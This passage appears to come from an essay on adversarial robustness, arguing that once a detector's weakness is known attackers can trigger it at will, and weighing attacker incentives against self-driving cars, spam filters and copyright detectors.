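The probability that the detector fails under condition c, written P(F | c) earlier, is the same before and after anyone learns of the weakness. But P(c), the probability of meeting that condition, can change. Until the weakness is known, P(c) depends on where the police happen to park. Afterwards, an attacker can raise it at will, so a low failure rate in past field data is no longer a guide to the future rate.

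Such knowledge may also apply to more than one scene. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) searched for realistic edits to backgrounds, weather and colours that fool a model, and could reuse those edits on other pictures of the same class.

Carlini and colleagues doubt that attackers have much financial motive to harm self-driving cars, and Gilmer and colleagues observe that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle attack on one. Feldman and colleagues did not test Tesla's own detector, so an attacker couldn't be sure that the lights would work on a Tesla. The danger is more immediate for spam filters and copyright detectors, because people already profit from getting past them and so have good reason to keep a list of ordinary inputs that work.
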